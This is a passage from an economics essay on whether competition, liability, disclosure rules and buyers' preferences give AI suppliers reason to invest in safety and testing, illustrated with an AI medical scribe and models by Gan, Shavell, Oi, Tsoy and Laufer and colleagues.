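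*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes conditions in which companies deploy as fast as possible despite expecting to lose by it, and calls them the "suicide region". It is more hopeful about liability. Fear of having to pay for a lesser but still ruinous disaster could deter releases that might cause one so severe that no courts would remain to hear a lawsuit. This is because the same faults could lead to either, and a company cannot know in advance which it would be.

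Little of this applies to scribe suppliers. The argument for racing at a loss depends on a catastrophe that would harm suppliers even if they dropped out. A supplier that leaves the scribe market does not suffer from its rivals' false diagnoses, so it has no reason to stay in a business that it expects to lose money on. Scribe suppliers do face much the same pressure to move engineers from safety to features.

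### If being first matters less

Both models assume that being first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. Companies that follow can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulations. Some research on other industries suggests that these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how competition for a commercial prize affects the speed of AI development and the chance of catastrophe. Three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A laboratory that gets ahead is more likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have. In the main example, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5. The laboratories take 18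 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If each month of lead counted for half as much, they would take 29 months and the chance would be 49%. If being first made no difference, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12%. A common rule designed to produce the best outcome for the three laboratories together would reduce the chance to 6%.

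The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the value of a lead so that the laboratories would race at the speed the scenario assumes, so the calculation is not evidence that the prize is large. The prize is also only part of the explanation. If the laboratories still competed for it but each took full account of the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%.

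Forcing the laboratories to do more safety work would help less than hoped, because they would respond by going faster. In Gan's model, when safety's share of computing power is raised from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. This leaves no computing power for serving customers, which brings in no revenue in the model. A real company has to serve its customers, so it would probably speed up by less.

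When one company slows down, its competitors may or may not follow. According to UChicago Harris, they should slow down too if the company can convincingly commit to a safer pace. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories slows slightly, the other two also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan also questions whether adding companies always reduces caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies. If each new laboratory instead brings its own computing power and its own danger, all of them may devote a smaller share to speed. Total risk still rose with every laboratory Gan added, up to five.

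The value of a lead depends on its source. Choi and colleagues list several possible sources, including customers' switching costs and user data that a supplier can use to improve its product. Both are weaker when customers switch easily or use several products, as the developers in Fradkin's OpenRouter data did. Customers who try a second product can keep using the first, so the early supplier's share of the market falls towards half and suppliers have less incentive to race. Racing is a more plausible explanation for the market in scribes, which are harder to replace, than for the sale of models to developers.

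Frontier laboratories may have another advantage that does not depend on customers. They use their own models to write code and do research, so the laboratory with the best model may be the quickest to build the next one. Customers' ability to switch suppliers easily can also keep up the pressure for speed. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a race with no finish line, in which companies have to keep releasing new products to stay ahead. Choi and colleagues and Gan each model a single contest, so neither model includes this continuing pressure.

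Competition rewards safety where the harm falls on the customer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, partly because making a product safer is often hard to distinguish from making it better. It argues that companies neglect rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. This leaves open whether competition also reduces ordinary harms to people who are not customers, such as a patient whose record lists a disease he does not have.

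For those harms, easy switching may not be enough. In the table, suppliers that expect to keep only 60% of the market wait because an unsafe release would cost them $110 million. If it would cost them only $50 million, early release would bring in $9 million on average and cost $5 million, and both suppliers would release early even if being first gave them no advantage. Society would still lose $8 million, the same amount as with only one supplier.

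## The view that proof costs too much and may show the product works badly

A supplier might do little testing even if customers would pay for a safer scribe and courts would charge it for every error. To be rewarded for safety, it has to show outsiders that the scribe is safe, and the evidence may cost more than the reward is worth. The tests may also show that the scribe works badly, which could lose the supplier sales it would have made without testing.

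### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a scribe makes a dangerous error in a proportion p of its notes, and errors in different notes are independent. The chance of checking n notes and finding no dangerous error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A supplier that finds none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest p it cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the highest p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

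The supplier therefore needs 30,000 notes without a dangerous error to claim that fewer than one in 10,000 contains one, and 3 million to claim fewer than one in a million. If a doctor takes five minutes to check each note and charges $100 an hour (both figures are invented), the checking costs $250,000 for the first claim and $25 million for the second. These costs are the same however many hospitals buy the scribe. If each hospital pays $100,000 a year, checking for the first claim would take a quarter of the supplier's yearly revenue with ten hospitals and a quarter of 1% with a thousand.

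A good scribe can also fail such a test by bad luck. A scribe that averages one dangerous error in 20,000 notes, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 notes without one. After a single error, the supplier would need about 47,000 notes in total to support the same claim. The notes must also be varied, because running 100 recordings through the scribe 300 times each produces 30,000 notes that mostly repeat the same difficulties.

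Showing that one version is safer than another takes a different calculation. Suppose a new safeguard might reduce the share of users who come to harm from 1% to 0.5%, and the supplier gives it to a random half of its users. The number it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 4,700 users in each group, of whom about 47 would come to harm without the safeguard and 23 with it. If both rates were ten times lower, each group would need about 47,000 users.

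By the same formula, a supplier would need about 765 years of operation with monitoring and 765 without it to confirm that the monitoring in the first section's example cut the yearly chance of harm from 3% to 1%. For harms that rare, managers have to rely on hazard analysis and judgement, which sceptical colleagues can easily dispute when setting a budget.

But finding errors is much cheaper than proving that they are rare. A supplier that checks 300 notes has a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs in 1% of notes. At the invented rates above, the check would cost $2,500. The physicians at Davis found potentially serious errors by grading only a few hundred notes. So the cost of proof may explain why a supplier cannot show that its scribe almost never does serious harm, but it is a poor excuse for not looking for common errors.

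### Proof by driving

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for self-driving cars was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

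Even that figure is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. If the cars had some fatal crashes, the company would need to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to show that they were 20% safer than human drivers. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the company could show that its cars injured people no more often than human drivers did by driving 3.9 million miles, or about two months, without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended adding simulations and pilot schemes in which companies, insurers, government and consumers share the liability.

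The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is the distance Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. From its own analyses, the company reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but it would satisfy their test only if nobody had died. The 95% figure does not show whether anyone died, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. A large difference in a common outcome takes far less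 driving to establish. Waymo says its Atlanta results, which show 86% fewer crashes causing injury, became statistically significant with just over 5.4 million miles driven there.

Waymo gathered this evidence on public roads, so other road users bore some of the risk. A scribe supplier could likewise gather evidence from its customers' use, and at a million notes a week it would soon have more than any pre-release test could provide. But somebody would still have to read the notes to find the errors, so wide use makes proof cheap only for harms that people notice without looking for them.

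### When the model changes

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same throughout the trials. A new version of the model may have a different p, so 30,000 clean notes from the old version do not establish that the new one is safe. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), standards and regulations in most fields where failures endanger people require makers to retest and recertify a system when they change it. A scribe supplier that updated its model every month and repeated the $250,000 test each time would spend $3 million a year on testing. A downstream firm may not control when it must retest, because the model provider can withdraw the version the firm tested.

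Performance can also decline without an update, as the conditions of use change. For example, a hospital might open a clinic for patients whose language the scribe handles badly. The National Academies' report therefore recommends checking systems continuously after release. It also notes that test sites cannot reproduce enough of the conditions a self-driving car will meet, so developers also need simulations, which they have to check against reality.

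In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), all IBM employees, proposed a sequence of studies for medical AI modelled on drug trials. It would start with laboratory tests of accuracy, followed by tests with the intended users, a large trial comparing doctors with and without the tool, and surveillance after release. They describe clinical studies of drugs and devices as highly resource-intensive, often requiring several sites with dedicated staff. If a system keeps learning, its developer may also have to repeat several phases at once. They think that developers ideally should not evaluate their own tools. An outside evaluator would make the results more credible, but the supplier would probably have to pay for one.

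Old evidence can still be useful after an update. The supplier could run both versions on the same 30,000 recordings and ask doctors to check only the notes that differ in substance. If 2% of the notes did, doctors would check 600, at a cost of about $5,000 instead of $250,000. This works best for small changes, because replacing the whole model might alter nearly every note. It also depends on software or staff who can recognise a difference that matters.

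### Woebot and the cost of authorisation

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises for anxiety and other problems. Its maker, Woebot Health, launched it in 2017 and retired it on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. Meeting those requirements had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also not explained how developers should test products based on large language models, so the company could not know how much evidence would be enough.

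Suppliers might have to test for many hazards. At an FDA committee meeting on generative AI for mental health, agency staff named hazards including failure to recognise a crisis, misinterpreted symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content. They also wanted robust monitoring after release.

Darcy's explanation is plausible, but a founder may find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit that customers preferred something else. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure to both regulatory uncertainty and a broader preference for generative AI. Woebot appears to have relied on scripted replies until it closed, by which time people could talk freely to general chatbots. The makers of those chatbots did not need FDA authorisation because they did not claim to treat any illness.

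Big Health, another company in the same field, found that proof could pay. It obtained FDA clearance for digital treatments for insomnia and anxiety. These are among nine treatments in a category that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to cover under its 2025 fee schedule. SVDaily's *Big Health Reels in a Big $23.7 Million* (2026), which reads like a company announcement, reports that investors then put in more money to expand sales of the treatments. Here a gatekeeper, a body whose approval a supplier needs before it can sell a product or get paid for it, made the evidence worth paying for. For years before that, companies had to produce the same kind of evidence with much less certainty that insurers would pay.

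Darcy kept a team of nine working on a new product that would avoid the FDA. When a regulator demands proof only from companies that make medical claims, a supplier can save the cost of proof by making no such claims. Its users may then get a product with less evidence behind it than Woebot had.

### When a supplier would rather not know

A supplier that can easily afford to test its product may still choose not to. Suppose buyers think a new AI product is 70% likely to work, the supplier knows no more than they do, and a sale would earn the supplier $10 million. A conclusive public test would cost $1 million. If buyers need only 50% confidence, the supplier earns $10 million without the test. With the test, it has a 70% chance of making the sale, so it expects to earn $6 million after paying for the test. If buyers need 90% confidence, the supplier earns nothing without the test and still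 expects $6 million with it. The supplier therefore tests only in the second case.

Testing leaves the supplier $4 million worse off with the undemanding buyers. The test itself costs $1 million, and the 30% chance of losing a $10 million sale adds an expected loss of $3 million. The supplier would refuse even a free test, so a government could not solve the problem just by making tests cheaper. Choosing not to test because the result could reduce sales or create liability is called strategic ignorance.

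Suppose that a product that doesn't work would also do $15 million of harm to patients. The test would then prevent $4.5 million of expected harm for $1 million, so society would gain from it. But the supplier would pay for the test only if it bore more than 89% of the harm, because otherwise its savings wouldn't exceed the $4 million that testing costs it.

The same reasoning could lead a supplier to study some risks and avoid others. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies have economic reasons not to thoroughly research or publicise findings that might hurt sales or attract regulation. They examined generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in real use, such as persuasion,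 hallucinations, and medical and financial uses.

That percentage fits strategic ignorance but is weak evidence for it. The universities have no product to protect, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with the same matters. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics lack access to companies' records of how people use their models, which may explain why the universities' share was little higher. The companies may also have learned about these risks from private studies they didn't publish.

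### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why silence should not help a supplier with something to hide. Suppose hospitals can buy five equally common kinds of AI scribe, worth $60,000, $70,000, $80,000, $90,000 and $100,000 a year to them. Each supplier knows which kind it sells and can prove it at no cost. If no supplier published anything, hospitals would pay the average, $80,000.

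The suppliers of the two best kinds would then publish their results to get a higher price. Hospitals would realise that the remaining scribes were worth $70,000 on average, so suppliers of $80,000 scribes would publish too. That would lower the average for the rest to $65,000, and suppliers of $70,000 scribes would also publish. Only suppliers of the worst kind would not publish. Hospitals would therefore know which scribes were the worst, and Akerlof's market for lemons would not develop.

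This argument fails if buyers do not know whether the supplier has any results. Ronald Dye, who studied what managers disclose to investors, made this point in 1985. Suppose there are ten scribe suppliers. Five have tested their scribes, one of each kind, and the other five have not. The untested scribes are worth $80,000 on average. The two suppliers whose tests showed values of $60,000 and $70,000 can now stay silent. A hospital that cannot tell them from the untested suppliers will pay the average value of all seven suppliers' scribes, about $75,700. The supplier of the worst scribe therefore gets about $15,700 more than it would by disclosing its result.

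A supplier that publishes no test results looks more suspicious as testing becomes more common. If 45 out of 50 suppliers had tested, hospitals would pay only about $67,100 for a scribe whose supplier published nothing, so even the supplier of a $70,000 scribe would do better to publish. A hospital can get some of the same effect by asking each supplier whether it has tested, provided that suppliers don't lie. In a new industry where many suppliers really haven't tested, a supplier that has tested and withheld the results can believably claim that it hasn't.

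The argument also requires that suppliers can produce evidence cheaply and that buyers can check it. If proof costs $250,000, a small supplier with an excellent scribe may stay silent because it cannot afford the test, and hospitals would be wrong to assume the worst.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a law requiring suppliers to publish their test results can reduce their incentive to test. One of the five untested suppliers in the example sells its scribe for $75,700. Without such a law, testing would give it a 60% chance of a result worth publishing, which would raise the price to $90,000 on average. Otherwise it could withhold the result and still get $75,700. Testing would therefore raise its expected price by about $8,600 per hospital.

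If the law forced suppliers to publish every result, hospitals would know that a supplier with no published results had not tested, and they would pay it $80,000. A supplier that tested would get more or less than that depending on the result, but the average would still be $80,000. Since testing would not raise its average income, the supplier would not pay for the test.

Shavell did not conclude that such laws are a mistake. Some testing only helps one supplier take sales from another, and society loses little if suppliers do less of it. A test is more valuable if it leads to a safer product or warns users of a danger they can avoid. In a 2012 paper on product risks, he and A. Mitchell Polinsky found that compulsory disclosure is better for consumers once a company has the information, but that companies gather more information when they may keep bad results to themselves. Either compulsory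 or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better overall.

They found the same when companies are liable only for negligence, meaning harm they cause by taking too little care. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, the choice of rule made no difference. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, and the company has reason to learn about it anyway.

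A regulator can avoid the problem by requiring a supplier both to test its product and to publish the results, as regulators do for new medicines. The supplier then cannot remain ignorant of how well its product works, but it must pay the full cost of proof.

### Knowledge as evidence in court

Test results can also help people who sue. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that American law rewarded chemical manufacturers for not studying the long-term safety of their products. An injured person had to prove that the product caused the injury, which was nearly impossible if nobody had done the research. The company was best placed to do it, but would have been producing evidence against itself.

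Suppose ten patients a year each suffer $1 million of harm from a scribe's errors. Without research into those errors, each patient has a 5% chance of winning in court, so the supplier expects to pay $0.5 million. With a test report showing that the supplier knew about the fault, each has a 50% chance, raising the expected payout to $5 million. Even if the test were free, it would save the supplier money only if it led to a repair that prevented more than nine of the ten injuries.

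These numbers are invented. A court might also penalise a supplier for failing to test when a careful company would have done so, and if courts did this more often, ignorance would protect suppliers less. Strauss and colleagues say that AI companies may likewise expose themselves to liability by sharing records of how their systems behave in use, and that outside researchers probably won't get access unless companies are protected from some lawsuits. Such protection could produce more knowledge about harm, but some of the people harmed would receive less compensation.

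### If the bad news would come out anyway

The argument for staying ignorant is weaker when the supplier can repair a fault before anybody else finds it. In the earlier example, buyers think the product is 70% likely to work and will buy at 50% confidence. If the supplier could test the product privately for $1 million and repair a faulty one for another $2 million, it would spend $1.6 million on average and be left with $8.4 million.

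That is still less than the $10 million it would earn by selling the product untested if nobody else would ever check. But if a rival or a customer was certain to test the product before the sale, the supplier would earn only $7 million on average by doing nothing. A private test becomes worthwhile once the chance of an outside test exceeds 53%. A supplier that could not fix the product, however, would do better to wait and let somebody else pay for the test.

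Rivals have a motive to expose a bad product, though they may hesitate for fear that others will examine theirs in return. Customers have the same motive, but each would prefer that another customer pay for the test. If a $1 million test would bring each of 30 hospitals a gain of $50,000, it would be worth $1.5 million to them together. No single hospital would buy it, but a group buying on behalf of all 30 could.

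Some suppliers act on bad news without being forced to. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Joe Braidwood launched the AI therapy platform Yara AI in 2024 and closed it after deciding it was too dangerous. Decisions like his protect the product's users, but they may leave the market to suppliers who worry less about the dangers or have not looked for them.

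An outsider has to check as many notes as the supplier does to find the same fault. A hospital can discover a fault that affects one note in 100 by checking a few hundred notes, so a supplier that ignores such a fault runs a real risk of exposure. The hospital would probably have to check tens of thousands of notes to find a fault that affects one in 10,000, and few hospitals would do so. A supplier that avoids learning about faults is therefore least likely to be caught when the faults are rare, and rare faults are also the most expensive for it to investigate.

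## The view that the market already pays for safety

Hospitals bear part of the cost of a scribe's errors, because their staff have to correct notes, answer complaints and sometimes repeat tests. A hospital that knows what the errors cost will pay less for a scribe that makes more of them. Oi (1973) built a theory of hazardous products on this idea in *The Economics of Product Safety*. He argued that demand for a risky product depends on its full price, which is the purchase price plus the damage the buyer can expect from using it. In his theory, buyers choose the grade of product with the lowest full price.

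Suppose one scribe costs $60,000 a year and makes errors that cost a hospital $30,000, while a rival costs $70,000 and makes errors that cost $10,000. (The numbers in this and the other scribe examples below are invented.) The full prices, including the cost of errors, are $90,000 and $80,000, so an informed hospital buys the rival. If the first supplier can remove $20,000 of errors by spending $5,000 per hospital, it can charge $65,000, offer a full price of $75,000 and win the hospital back.

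Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, writes the full price as P = p + x + r(x)L, where p is the price before safety spending, x is what the seller spends on safety, r(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the loss it causes. Sellers competing for informed buyers will keep raising x as long as another dollar of safety reduces the expected loss, r(x)L, by more than a dollar.

Oi wrote in the magazine article *Safety at Any Price?* (1977) that sellers of the more hazardous cutting tools have to accept lower prices, and that a company that sells excessively defective goods will lose future sales. He also pointed out that people don't always buy the safest ladder. On his account, accidents alone are not evidence of neglect, because buyers may prefer a cheaper product that carries some risk.

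Oi also found that, under fairly plausible conditions, making sellers pay for accidents might lead them to produce more of the more dangerous products, contrary to the belief that it would drive those products out. Suppose a careless scribe costs $50,000 to supply and a careful one $65,000, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. At one of five hospitals, errors would cost $30,000 with the careless scribe and $3,000 with the careful one. At the other four, they would cost $5,000 and $500. If hospitals bear these costs, the first buys the careful scribe and the others buy the careless one. If suppliers must instead compensate every hospital and cannot tell the hospitals apart, the careless scribe's price rises by $10,000, the average cost of its errors. At $60,000, it is still less than the careful scribe costs to supply. A fully compensated hospital has no reason to pay more, so all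 five buy the careless scribe.

### Buyers who see only part of the risk

Goldberg (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, objected that product safety is a problem only when buyers are poorly informed, so a theory that mostly assumes full information is a doubtful guide to policy. Oi (1974) replied that he could easily adapt his model to buyers with imperfect information.

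Partial information can indeed be enough. The improvement described above costs $5,000 and removes $20,000 of errors, so it pays for itself if hospitals notice just over a quarter of the difference. Safety measures whose benefits barely exceed their cost pay for themselves only if buyers are much better informed.

Oi accepted that people may underestimate risks, especially small ones, but he thought most of the evidence for this was anecdotal. He cited a survey in which workers' rankings of dangerous industries closely matched official injury rates. The survey is weaker support for the view that the market pays for safety in AI scribes, because workers see colleagues get hurt, but nobody may notice that a note has left something out.

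Later supporters of this view also state its conditions. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* argues that companies would often improve safety even without liability, because harming customers is likely to reduce sales. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes the same argument, assuming that consumers are fully informed of the risks. Oi treated harm to third parties, such as people who breathe a pulp mill's pollution, as a separate problem. Patients are in a similar position, although a hospital has more reason to care about its patients than a mill has to care about its neighbours.

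### Safety as a selling point

Some AI executives say customers already reward safety. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, told a Stanford audience in 2026 that most businesses do not want unsafe models and that "It's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. In *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she compares the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a car maker's crash-test results. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large business customers.

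Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, and customers can prefer a safer product without being willing to pay more for it. Anthropic's models may also have won business because they write good code. Amodei acknowledged at Stanford that safety conflicts with customers' wish to get new models quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, reports that her brother Dario, the chief executive, has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

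The reward for safety may also depend on who the customers are. TechRadar reports that Dario Amodei sees Anthropic's focus on business customers as a way to avoid a conflict between its values and its income, and contrasts it with companies that depend on engagement and advertising. A bank loses money when a model misleads its staff, but a company that sells advertising may profit from a chatbot that people struggle to stop using. Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI worked on an audience of engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors. It compares them with safety claims by airlines, which stopped using the word "safe" because it made passengers think about crashes.

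Critics see these claims as marketing or as an attempt to keep out competitors. The same article about Daniela Amodei quotes an accusation made in October 2025 by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, that Anthropic is "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means influencing rules so that they serve the industry, or one company in it, rather than the public. A rule requiring the $250,000 test described in the previous section might force a small supplier to close but would barely affect a large one. The large supplier could therefore profit from the rule even if no hospital would pay extra for safety. The rule might still be worth having, even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

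Even if safety is only marketing, the executives are partly right, because safety claims would not attract customers who did not care about safety. But customers who cannot check the claims may reward the kind of safety theater that Koopman described among self-driving car companies.

### Safety work that improves the product

Suppliers have a commercial reason to do safety work that also makes their products more useful, even if their customers don't care about safety. Training a model to follow instructions is the best-known example. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described training versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on human demonstrations and on people's rankings of its answers. One of these versions had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but human raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175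 billion. On tasks that had to rely on a supplied text, such as summarising, the newly trained models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original. A company selling an AI scribe would pay for that improvement even if it didn't care about safety.

The training also made the models worse at some standard language tests, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing in some of the original training.

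In the first section's example, a supplier that bore a tenth of the harm needed another $0.8 million from customers to justify monitoring. It might earn that much if the monitoring also showed which notes doctors kept rewriting, but it would earn much less from searching old records for a false diagnosis. The argument that the market already pays for safety is therefore weaker for faults that affect only other people than for faults that annoy the buyer.

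### A model provider and its competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculates how much safety work companies would do if they cared only about profit. Tsoy assumes that one model provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes causes an accident, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The accident then damages the agency's reputation or leads to a penalty.

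Both the provider and the firms can make accidents rarer by collecting safety data (examples for further training). The provider first decides how much to collect. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, decides how much data to add and chooses how much to sell. The provider's data help every firm, but each firm's own data fit its task better.

Let N be the total amount of useful safety data behind a firm's chatbot, including the usable part of the provider's data. The firm's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/N^β. Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training, b is the accident penalty, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulate. If each unit of data costs λ, and A is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one dollar, the firm chooses N to minimise

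Ab/N^β + λN.

It stops collecting when the next unit of data would save exactly what it costs, or βAb/N^(β+1) = λ. Solving for N gives the firm's target:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, this becomes k = √(bA/λ). Doubling the accident penalty b multiplies the target by √2, an increase of about 41%. The accidents that training can prevent fall by 29%, and halving them would require quadrupling the penalty.

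The target includes the provider's contribution, so the firm's own collection can rise by more than 41%. If the target rises from 1,000 units to 1,414 and the provider's data count for 400 units, the firm's own collection rises 69%, from 600 units to 1,014.

Downstream firms generally collect more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. For example, if there are five firms, β is 1, and product substitutability is 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), each firm's target is 53% above the level that would maximise industry profit, by Tsoy's formulas.

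That level leaves out the benefit to consumers when lower costs lead to lower prices. Tsoy's main welfare measure adds this benefit to the industry's profit, and by that measure the same five firms collect about 3% too little. If their products were closer substitutes, with a substitutability of 0.8, they would collect about 9% too much. But more competitors do not always mean more safety. At a substitutability of 0.5, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from cutting its unit costs.

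The provider, on the other hand, may invest too little. Suppose it could spend $3 million on safety data that would save ten downstream firms $0.5 million each. If bargaining gives the provider half of each firm's saving, it can collect only $2.5 million of the $5 million total through higher fees, so it declines to invest. The firms would be willing to pay the full $3 million together, but each negotiates its own fee.

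If the downstream firms also collect data, they make up for what the provider leaves out until they reach their targets. Safety may then be no lower, but ten firms each pay for work the provider could have done once. Safety can fall when it would be cheapest for the provider to do all the work.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms. Adding new liability usually leads to more safety data if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly reduces profits and therefore the incentive to invest.

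These results depend on accidents costing the downstream firm something. If a scribe supplier bears only a tenth of the cost of its errors, b is a tenth as large. With β = 1, the supplier's target then falls to 32% of what it would be if it bore the whole cost, and preventable accidents are about three times as common.

Tsoy's main welfare measure also omits the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level of investment by that measure may still leave too many people hurt. Adding this harm, as an appendix does, usually raises the best level of investment but can lower it, because safer chatbots are cheaper to run, firms then use them more, and some accidents happen however much training the chatbots get. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the firms are alike, that no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out of the market, and that more safety data never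 make the product less useful.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for downstream firms never reduces safety as long as they stay in the market. A standard below the firms' target has no effect, and a higher one makes them collect more data, although a very strict one could make AI unprofitable. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion with a model of one provider and one downstream firm.

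The provider brings the product to a certain level of safety, which the firm can then raise. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest example, revenue equals that final level, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. The table shows what happens if they split the revenue equally. The row for a minimum of 0.38 is calculated from the same formulas.

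| Rule | Safety from provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Firm must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the firm adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so the provider knows that the final product will lack any safety it leaves out. Once the law requires the firm to reach 0.49, the provider can add no safety and leave the firm to meet the standard alone. The firm does so because it still makes a tiny profit. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, or to 0.38 under the weaker rule.

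Regulating both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each would gain if both did more on safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The law removes that problem by binding both. A company might therefore ask for regulation to make its partners do their share, rather than to shut out rivals.

Tsoy says the models differ because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and do not directly model downstream competition and bargaining. The cost assumptions seem to matter most. In Tsoy's model, each unit of data costs the same, so a firm aims for a fixed total and fills any gap left by the provider even without a rule. With quadratic costs, the firm adds a fixed amount and leaves the gap until a rule forces it to act.

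The timing of the bargain also differs. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after collecting data, so it can charge each firm for part of what the data save it. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on their shares of revenue before either invests, so the provider gets nothing for reducing the firm's costs. The provider therefore has no reason to contribute once the firm is certain to do no more than meet the standard.

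For scribes, the English standard DCB0129 places duties on the company that sells the tool, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model. This may weaken the model provider's incentives, depending partly on how the provider sets its fees. Tsoy's provider collects a share of each customer's savings, which would be hard for a provider that charges every small customer the same published price per token. But such a provider also sells to thousands of firms in other industries, so a rule for scribes alone would probably have little effect on how it trains its models.

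### Who notices and who pays

The view that the market already pays for safety depends on buyers being able to detect a safer product and on suppliers bearing most of the harm their products do, either directly or through the prices customers will pay. In the first section's example, monitoring costs $1 million a year and prevents $2 million of expected harm. Suppose the supplier bears a tenth of that harm, hospitals bear 40%, and patients and public funds bear the rest. Monitoring would then save the supplier $0.2 million, and hospitals that could see the whole improvement would pay up to $0.8 million more for the scribe, so the supplier would at best break even. If hospitals could detect only half of the improvement, the supplier would gain at most $0.6 million from monitoring and would not pay for it. A supplier that bore more than half of the harm would pay for monitoring even if no hospital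 noticed the difference.

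## Whether customers choose and pay for safer AI

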